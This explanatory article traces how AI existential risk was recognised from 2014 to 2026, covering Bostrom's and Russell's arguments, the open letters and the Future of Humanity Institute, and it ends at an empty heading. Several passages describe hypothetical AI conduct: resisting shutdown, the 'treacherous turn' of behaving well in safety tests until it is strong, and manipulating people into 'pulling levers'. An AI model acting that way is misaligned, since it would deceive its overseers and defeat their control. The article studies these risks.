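# Recognition of advanced AI as a threat to human survival, 2014 to 2026

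## What counts as recognising an existential threat from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. In 2014 the people who took this possibility seriously were mostly a few philosophers and scientists. By 2026 they included the heads of AI companies, members of legislatures and, in polls, majorities of the public. Whether that counts as recognising a threat depends on what one means by recognition, and on how one defines a few terms that people in the debate often use loosely.

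### The terms of the claim

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A chess program is not AGI however well it plays, because it does nothing else. There is little agreement on a more precise definition. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complained that the criteria for AGI kept changing and proposed a test that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The test covers ten broad abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics and working memory, taken from the theory behind most modern clinical intelligence tests. Each ability is worth a tenth of the marks. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored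 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

Critics have challenged these definitions on several grounds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human thinking is not really general, and faults Hassabis's version for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the test with a precise reference group but notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors do not state whether a system passes simply by performing well when prompted. This matters because people mainly fear systems that pursue goals on their own. A machine that never acts unprompted could pass an exam for well-educated adults, and a dangerous one might fail it on memory. Experts who disagree about whether AGI threatens humanity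 may therefore have different kinds of system in mind.

Superintelligence, a stronger notion than AGI, is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone might build one. Most of the warnings are about superintelligence, with AGI as the stage before it.

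The statistician I. J. Good linked AGI to superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good also thought it fairly probable that, once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would get them an ultraintelligent one. People who accept this reasoning will tend to treat AGI and superintelligence as one problem, with perhaps only a short interval between them, while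 those who doubt it can expect AGI soon and still regard superintelligence as remote.

Existential risk has a more exact definition, which is wider than the phrase suggests. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war does not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition goes beyond extinction because people who analyse these risks worry at least as much about other outcomes that would be similarly bad.

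Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes events that would curtail humanity's potential, so applying it requires a view of what that potential is. His own view included humanity developing into something "posthuman", an ambition that not everyone shares. Because the definition covers more than extinction, a poll question about extinction and a philosopher's estimate of existential risk measure different things, even when a headline puts them side by side.

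A disaster also doesn't have to be likely to count as a "risk" here. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Beforehand, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some probability of it happening. A person can therefore recognise a risk in this sense and still expect everything to turn out fine.

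Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over humanity's future, with or without extinction, and it can happen without an attack. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) reprinted a passage in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found it hard to admit that he saw some merit in the reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by independent experts, has a chapter on loss of control under "malfunctions" and another on human autonomy under "systemic risks".

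Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an example of what happens without it. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The death is a side effect of the machine pursuing its goal and involves no ill will.

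Burden describes work by Nate Soares and others on why an off switch, the obvious remedy, is harder to design than it sounds. Suppose a system acts to get the highest score, and its designers must decide how many points it gets for letting someone switch it off. If it gets too few, it will resist. If it gets too many, it has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers choose a number that makes the system indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

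A system is also always aligned with somebody, and Burden's definition allows this to be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In the second scenario in Kaczynski's passage, humans keep control of the machines, but those humans are a tiny elite who no longer need anyone else's work and may decide to let the rest die out. Because the machines in this scenario do exactly what their owners want, solving alignment in the narrow sense would not remove the danger.

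### Five meanings of recognition

People mostly learn to take a danger seriously by living through a few cases of it. Bostrom observed that existential risks do not allow this, since nobody can learn by trial and error where the first error is final, and he suspected that people might find such risks hard to take seriously because they have never witnessed one. Recognition has to come before the event, on the strength of argument and of whatever smaller signs there are. It can mean any of the following:

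1. An expert assigns the risk a real probability, one large enough to bear on what people ought to do.
2. An expert says so publicly.
3. The public agrees when someone asks.
4. The public ranks the risk among its priorities.
5. A government acts on it.

Good came to see AI as a threat to human survival but did not say so publicly. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, a professional society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked him for a short biography. He wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", and that because of international competition nobody could prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker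 James Barrat describes getting a copy after Good's death from his former assistant, who was probably the only person who knew it existed. Readers continued to quote the 1965 claim during the last decade of Good's life, when he thought the intelligence explosion, an idea he had originated, might well end the human race.

Even the belief is hard to assess, because a probability alone is little guide to how alarmed somebody is or what they want done. Joy's essay reports two estimates from around 2000, both covering dangers of every kind. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Kurzweil's odds allow for a chance of failure well above 30 per cent, yet he was strongly enthusiastic about the technology.

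Accounts of this subject rely heavily on signatures on open letters because public statements are easier to observe than beliefs. These statements are also easy to misread, since people may sign the same sentence with quite different probabilities in mind, and those running companies or seeking grants may have other reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

Members of the public can agree that AI threatens human survival without the issue having much salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI could end humanity, then vote based on rents and hospital waiting lists. Agreeing with a pollster doesn't require them to weigh AI against anything else, so a question that makes people choose between AI and the cost of living is a harder test, and a politician will care much more about the result.

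Governments can know of a danger without acting on it. Australia had a representative on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which is meant to inform policy. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's page on it, updated in June 2026. A chapter on loss of control does not require any minister to act. Government action can range from signing a declaration at a summit to passing a law with penalties.

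Recognition in these senses can occur in any order. A government might act on expert advice while most voters are focused on other issues. The public might also worry about killer machines, as film audiences long have, without having heard of any expert.

### The idea before 2014

The British mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". A year earlier, as Burden notes, he had written that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often omit.

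For decades the subject stayed close to science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race", and the astronomer Martin Rees placed him and Ray Kurzweil on the visionary fringe or beyond it. Bill Joy was harder to dismiss because he was the chief scientist of a large computer company. In an essay in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, he warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all get out of control because they could copy themselves. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030.

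In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its first stated mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. MIRI now wants AI development stopped until someone solves alignment. According to MIRI's own history, the founders set out to speed up progress, and Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003. Burden finds it unclear exactly when the institute changed course.

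Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls three salaried researchers besides the director and an early focus on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was not yet the institute's main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

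### Four positions on the warning

People who warn of an existential threat from AI believe that superintelligence could well destroy or disempower humanity, and that people should act before anyone builds it. Some opponents consider the threat speculative, or too remote to guide decisions now. Others argue that talk of extinction serves the interests of those who engage in it and distracts from harm AI is already doing. A third group believes that slowing AI down is the greater danger, because people would forgo its benefits and lose ground to rivals.

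## The early warnings, 2014 to 2022

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine far cleverer than people would be very hard to control and might destroy them while pursuing an ordinary goal. The book became a bestseller. Most public warnings over the next eight years drew on his reasoning or on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of it.

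### Bostrom's argument

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper that became a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A planner can apply that skill to any end, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on a beach. The paper therefore disputed the common assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to do no harm.

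Bostrom argued that a machine could be superb at planning, which is what makes it powerful, and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He could therefore answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them, without denying that such truths exist. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, including at moving all his suffering to Tuesdays.

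The thesis is about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary from the month the book came out, stressed that Bostrom supposes only that someone *could* program a superintelligence with stable and overriding final goals. To show that this was dangerous, he needed a reason to expect bad goals in practice. His reason was that simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are probably easier to build than good ones, because human welfare is hard to define.

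Bostrom listed five intermediate aims that are useful for almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to calculate pi has a reason to avoid being turned off even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't calculate pi once it is off. Even a modest goal can give a machine a reason to acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count repeatedly, and it would have no reason to stop unless checking meant giving up something it valued more.

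Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and he gave it conditions that popular accounts tend to omit. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might also gain little from expanding if rivals of similar power had already taken the available resources. The case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a system with no serious rivals, so the strength of the argument depends largely on whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else. In the book, Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion might well produce such a lead.

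People would then be a possible threat to the machine's plans and, because they are made of matter, a resource. The machine might cooperate with them for as long as that served its goal. But if it came to expect more digits of pi from a world without people, Bostrom wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". In *Superintelligence* he named this the treacherous turn. While a system is weak, it has the same reason to behave well whether its goals are good or bad, so good behaviour in safety tests is poor evidence of good goals. Bostrom imagined years in which each smarter generation of machines caused fewer accidents than the last. People would reasonably conclude that smarter machines were safer, which would be true only until the machines were strong enough to act against them.

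One can accept both theses and still reject the conclusion, because the argument concerns only agents that pursue a fixed goal without limit. Some of Bostrom's colleagues doubted that AI would take this form. According to Sandberg, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that there is often little need for a system with goals of its own, and that a collection of specialised AI services could do much of the same work at less risk. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told the journalist Ough in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that the forecast of a single system breaking out and taking over the world had come to look outdated, though the technology might yet develop in a way that made it seem correct again.

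### Russell's version

Many AI researchers held it against Bostrom that he was a philosopher. Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider. He was a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and he had begun to speak publicly about the danger in 2013. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traced it to the way his field defined its task. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and then make it as good as possible at achieving it. If they have left something out of the objective, a more competent machine does more harm. Russell compared this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. In one of Russell's examples, a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a chemical process that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

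The same fault occurs in simpler machines. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) described a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It does best by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Even an engineer who dismissed talk of superintelligence could recognise this as an ordinary bug. The designer can fix it by telling the robot to keep the floor clean instead. In general, though, nobody can prove that an instruction is the right one, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

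Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. He had worked since the 1990s on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from how they behave.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. In Russell's example, a robot is considering whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. As far as it can tell, the booking might be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It can do one of three things:

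- It can book at once, which is worth +10 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the booking and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. She will let it go ahead if the value is positive, which has a 60 per cent chance, and the average value in those cases is +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or +18.

So the robot does best by letting the human control the off switch. If U is the plan's value to her, waiting for her decision is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than zero or the expected value of U.

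The same arithmetic shows the scheme's limits. If the robot becomes sure the booking is good, it gains nothing by waiting. If the owner often makes mistakes, the robot may do better to ignore her. Researchers at MIRI developed the first point, arguing that a machine that had learned all it could from watching people would have no further reason to defer to them, and that if its assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences were wrong, it would be confident in wrong conclusions. People also act against their own interests and want incompatible things. Russell acknowledged such difficulties and offered his principles as a direction for research.

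### The warning reaches the newspapers

In April 2014, some months before Bostrom's book came out, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published a warning about AI in the press. The British version, The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, opened with a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether it can be controlled at all. They wrote that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet this was "more or less what is happening with AI".

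The article warned that *dismissing* the idea of highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. This became its most quoted phrase, but io9 distorted it in the headline *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, which presented AI itself as the possible mistake.

A small group of people was behind these early statements. The four authors complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside non-profit institutes such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute only that spring, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and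 three others. Volunteers ran it, and its stated purpose was to reduce existential risks.

Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk made the subject famous. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Their remarks got far more attention than Russell's lectures. Because neither man was an AI researcher, they also gave people in the field a reason to see the subject as a concern of outsiders.

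### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute then tried to involve AI researchers. It held a private conference with the Cambridge centre (CSER) in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, which Tallinn paid for. About a week later, the institute published an open letter. CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The number of signatories later passed 8,000.

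The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was very mild. It said that AI was progressing steadily and that its potential benefits were huge, adding that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". It called it important "to research how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its only demand was for more research into keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial" as they became more capable, which meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "extinction", "superintelligence" or "existential", and its closest reference to a danger is the word "pitfalls".

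*New Scientist* ran the headline "Big science names sign open letter detailing AI danger". The BBC's was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research and made no pledge. *Wired* wrote that the arrival of AI "Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". Reporters saw Hawking's and Musk's names on the list and interpreted the letter in light of the two men's remarks the previous year.

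The signatories included people with nearly opposite views. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI signed, as did Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided coverage of the risks was giving his field a bad name. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between the two camps. Etzioni could sign because it praised AI and called for work that any engineer would approve of. To Yudkowsky, the letter was the profession's endorsement of research he had long been asking for.

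The longer agenda that came with the letter went further, though it too assumed little. Russell and colleagues began with near-term matters such as unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. In a later part they discussed systems that might resist shutdown or acquire resources, and quoted a Stanford research programme on the possibility of losing control to superintelligences. They justified this work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably not burn down. They assumed only a "non-negligible" probability that AI would surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They reminded doubters that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

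A reader could accept all of this without believing that AI might kill everyone. An earlier panel of the main American association of AI researchers had looked at long-term risks in 2008 and 2009. Its members reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion but still recommended more research into how complex systems might behave unexpectedly. The 2015 signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers thought safety a proper subject for study, but almost no evidence of how many thought humanity was in danger.

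On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in line with the letter, to keep AI "beneficial for humanity", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Ough calls this the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

In January 2017 the institute held a larger conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, and this time the text mentioned the threat. Each principle had the support of at least 90% of those who voted on it. Most dealt with research culture and ethics, but one called for planning against risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Another warned against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus on them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed, along with Hawking, Musk and many AI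 researchers.

The principles were not binding, and their wording still left room for doubters. The participants asked for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who expected no impact could sign and do nothing.

### How AI researchers received the warning

Many researchers disliked being associated with the idea that AI could threaten human survival. Critics called the 2015 agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues "vigorously" contested. Others dismissed *Superintelligence* as philosophy. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's standing counted for less than one might expect, because the field was turning to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and some of the younger researchers saw him as part of the older, logic-based school. The leaders of deep learning,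 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, had all signed the 2015 letter, but they played down the risk of extinction when journalists asked. Bengio soon softened a little, and came to think it reasonable for a few people to work on the problem while everyone else dealt with more pressing ones.

There were intellectual reasons for this. The AI systems of 2015 could label photographs and play video games, and nobody knew how to build the kind of machine Bostrom described. Research on controlling such a machine looked premature and quite possibly useless, since it might work on different principles from existing systems. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. He and his colleagues responded by attending AI conferences and publishing there.

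In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of ways in which a learning system might cause accidents, such as by exploiting a flaw in its reward or by damaging things its designers had left out of its objective. The paper said that one need not invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss such accidents. Safety research became respectable largely as the study of such accidents, and a young researcher could now work on it without ridicule. Colleagues would listen politely, but very few changed their plans because they thought their work might end in human extinction.

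### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's institute at Oxford did as much as any organisation to turn the warning into a field of professional research. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its members studied whether people could confine a dangerous system, make it indifferent to being interrupted, or have it learn human values by observation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race between AI developers and found that competitors have a reason to skimp on safety when the winner takes everything. Institute researchers also pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts, including one by Bostrom and Vincent Müller.

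Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance there in 2017. According to Sandberg, the reasoning was that a technical solution might not be enough unless someone made sure developers used it. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, also on the staff, published *The Precipice*, in which he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten.

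From 2018 the institute's Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to find a topic. The institute also paid for doctorates at Oxford in fields from law to zoology. It had about 40 staff at its peak, and former members went on to AI companies, research organisations and government agencies. Two of them, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its outputs. According to Ough, every major large language model now depends on this method.

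Officials also invited researchers to speak. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015, Dafoe addressed a subcommittee of the European Parliament, and eight members of the institute presented to the British parliament. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021.

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring, and much of a £13.3 million grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

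Oxford gave little explanation. Its public statement said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He had asked whether the decision had anything to do with a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur, and he said the university denied any connection. Oxford has not contradicted his account. Bostrom had published the email himself, with an apology, in January 2023, after learning that a critic was likely to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated, then concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

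Staff blamed bureaucracy. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation", and one administrator invented a unit called the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also conceded that staff had neglected university politics and misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would receive their messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member, wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scholars' programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's thinking and criticised his management. Nearly all the detail comes from the institute's side, since the chair of the faculty declined to comment. The available evidence points to a quarrel over administration, and nobody has produced evidence that Oxford closed the institute because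 the university rejected the warning about AI.

Its record is open to dispute on other grounds. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the work was of low quality, and that treating dangers such as AI and pandemics separately obscured the institutions that produce them all. Ough also raises the possibility that *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote to make people careful, may have encouraged some readers to build a superintelligent machine by vividly describing how powerful it would be. In 2015 Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

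## Leading scientists endorse the warning, 2023 to 2025

In spring 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both played down the risk of extinction, said publicly that they had changed their minds. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. The leading AI companies all used methods that Hinton and Bengio had helped invent, which made it hard for critics to call them outsiders.

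OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023 prompted the change. Both men mainly revised their estimates of how soon somebody might build a powerful machine, and neither reported a new argument for why one would be dangerous.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he said in an interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. He had also long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. GPT-4 made him doubt both beliefs. According to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that it "eclipses a person" in general knowledge and could already do some reasoning, though not as well as a person. He expected its reasoning to improve quickly.

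Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a May 2023 talk in which Hinton compared AI models with brains. He said the models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He added that if many copies of a model run on different machines and one learns something, "all the others know it". By contrast, a person who understands quantum mechanics can pass that understanding on only by teaching, which is slow and painful.

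This suggested a route from human-level to superhuman AI that did not depend on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Machines that learned only as well as people do would still overtake humans, because they could pool the experience of all their copies.

Hinton argued, as Bostrom had, that such machines would be dangerous because of instrumental convergence: a system that can set its own subgoals will soon seek more control. He said it would not need robots or weapons if it was good enough at manipulating people, because it could "get us to pull levers".

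Hinton announced in early May that he was leaving Google and said that his age, 75, was part of the reason. He wanted AI development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to a second Fortune article (2023), and told CNN (2023) that he had not signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He admitted that he had no solution. The only hope he offered was that countries had a reason to cooperate, because a machine takeover would be bad for all of them.

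### Bengio's reasons

Bengio had known the argument for years. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were far less capable than people, and he saw little point in designing safeguards for machines of an unknown kind. His own research aimed to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which he thought they lacked.

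Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 was noticeably better at reasoning, and as far as he could tell OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had argued in print that such systems were missing an ingredient, and he had spent two years working on how to supply it. He now thought that whatever was still missing might be supplied soon. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

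Much of his earlier case for waiting had depended on the longer estimate. In the same piece, he considered the objection that nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He replied that AI was well past that stage, since more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT. He said researchers also had a working idea of what a superhuman system would look like, which was a large neural network like the current ones but with better reasoning.

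Bengio put 95 per cent confidence on his new range in June and 90 per cent in August, both high figures given that he had just moved his estimate by decades. He and Hinton were judging the pace of progress in their own field, and both said they had recently misjudged it.

Bengio answered that uncertainty called for precaution. He cited a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10 per cent. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

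Bengio also gave more weight than Bostrom had to people who would deliberately use AI to kill. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, from May 2023, he argued that once a recipe for a dangerous system was widely available, one or two genocidal people would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if alignment had been solved. He therefore called for licensing, audits and capability tests to control who could build the most powerful systems. He thought it safest for international organisations to develop them, and not on behalf of any single company or country.

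### The pause letter, March 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that this point had come.

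The letter covered a wide range of dangers, including propaganda, the loss of jobs, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its main text does not contain the word "extinction". Someone worried only about disinformation could sign it, and Bengio's reasons for signing were close to that. Soon afterwards, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he mainly feared what people would do with such systems, and the concentration of power. He called it "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and he distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk. He had little hope that companies would slow down.

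Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, also signed. Brown counted more than 27,000 signatures in May 2023, the total had passed 30,000 a year after publication, and the institute's page later showed 31,810. Hinton had refused to sign because he thought a pause was impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought a pause was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, by force if necessary.

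No company paused. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up" (Aguirre, 2024). He also pointed to much government activity since the letter, including an American executive order, a summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to this. The European Commission, for example, had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. But the letter did make it normal for newspapers and politicians to discuss stopping AI development, which almost nobody outside a small circle had proposed before.

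### The Statement on AI Risk, May 2023

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested a one-sentence statement instead of a long letter because more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May. The signatories said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

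The statement left out the long list of other harms and the demand for a pause. This brought in Hinton and others who had stayed away from the March letter, as well as the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories on the day of its release, none from Amazon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. It also listed professors from Chinese universities. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is more reliable than the much longer lists on open petitions.

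The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern. A researcher who privately feared extinction might have kept quiet for years for fear of ridicule. Once Hinton, Bengio and Altman had signed, colleagues could not ridicule that researcher's concern without ridiculing theirs too. Critics soon charged that some signatories wanted favourable regulation, but even if that was true of every company head, it would not explain why professors signed.

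Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The signatories had asked governments to treat the risk as a priority but had not proposed any specific measures, so a government could agree without changing a law.

### The Superintelligence Statement, October 2025

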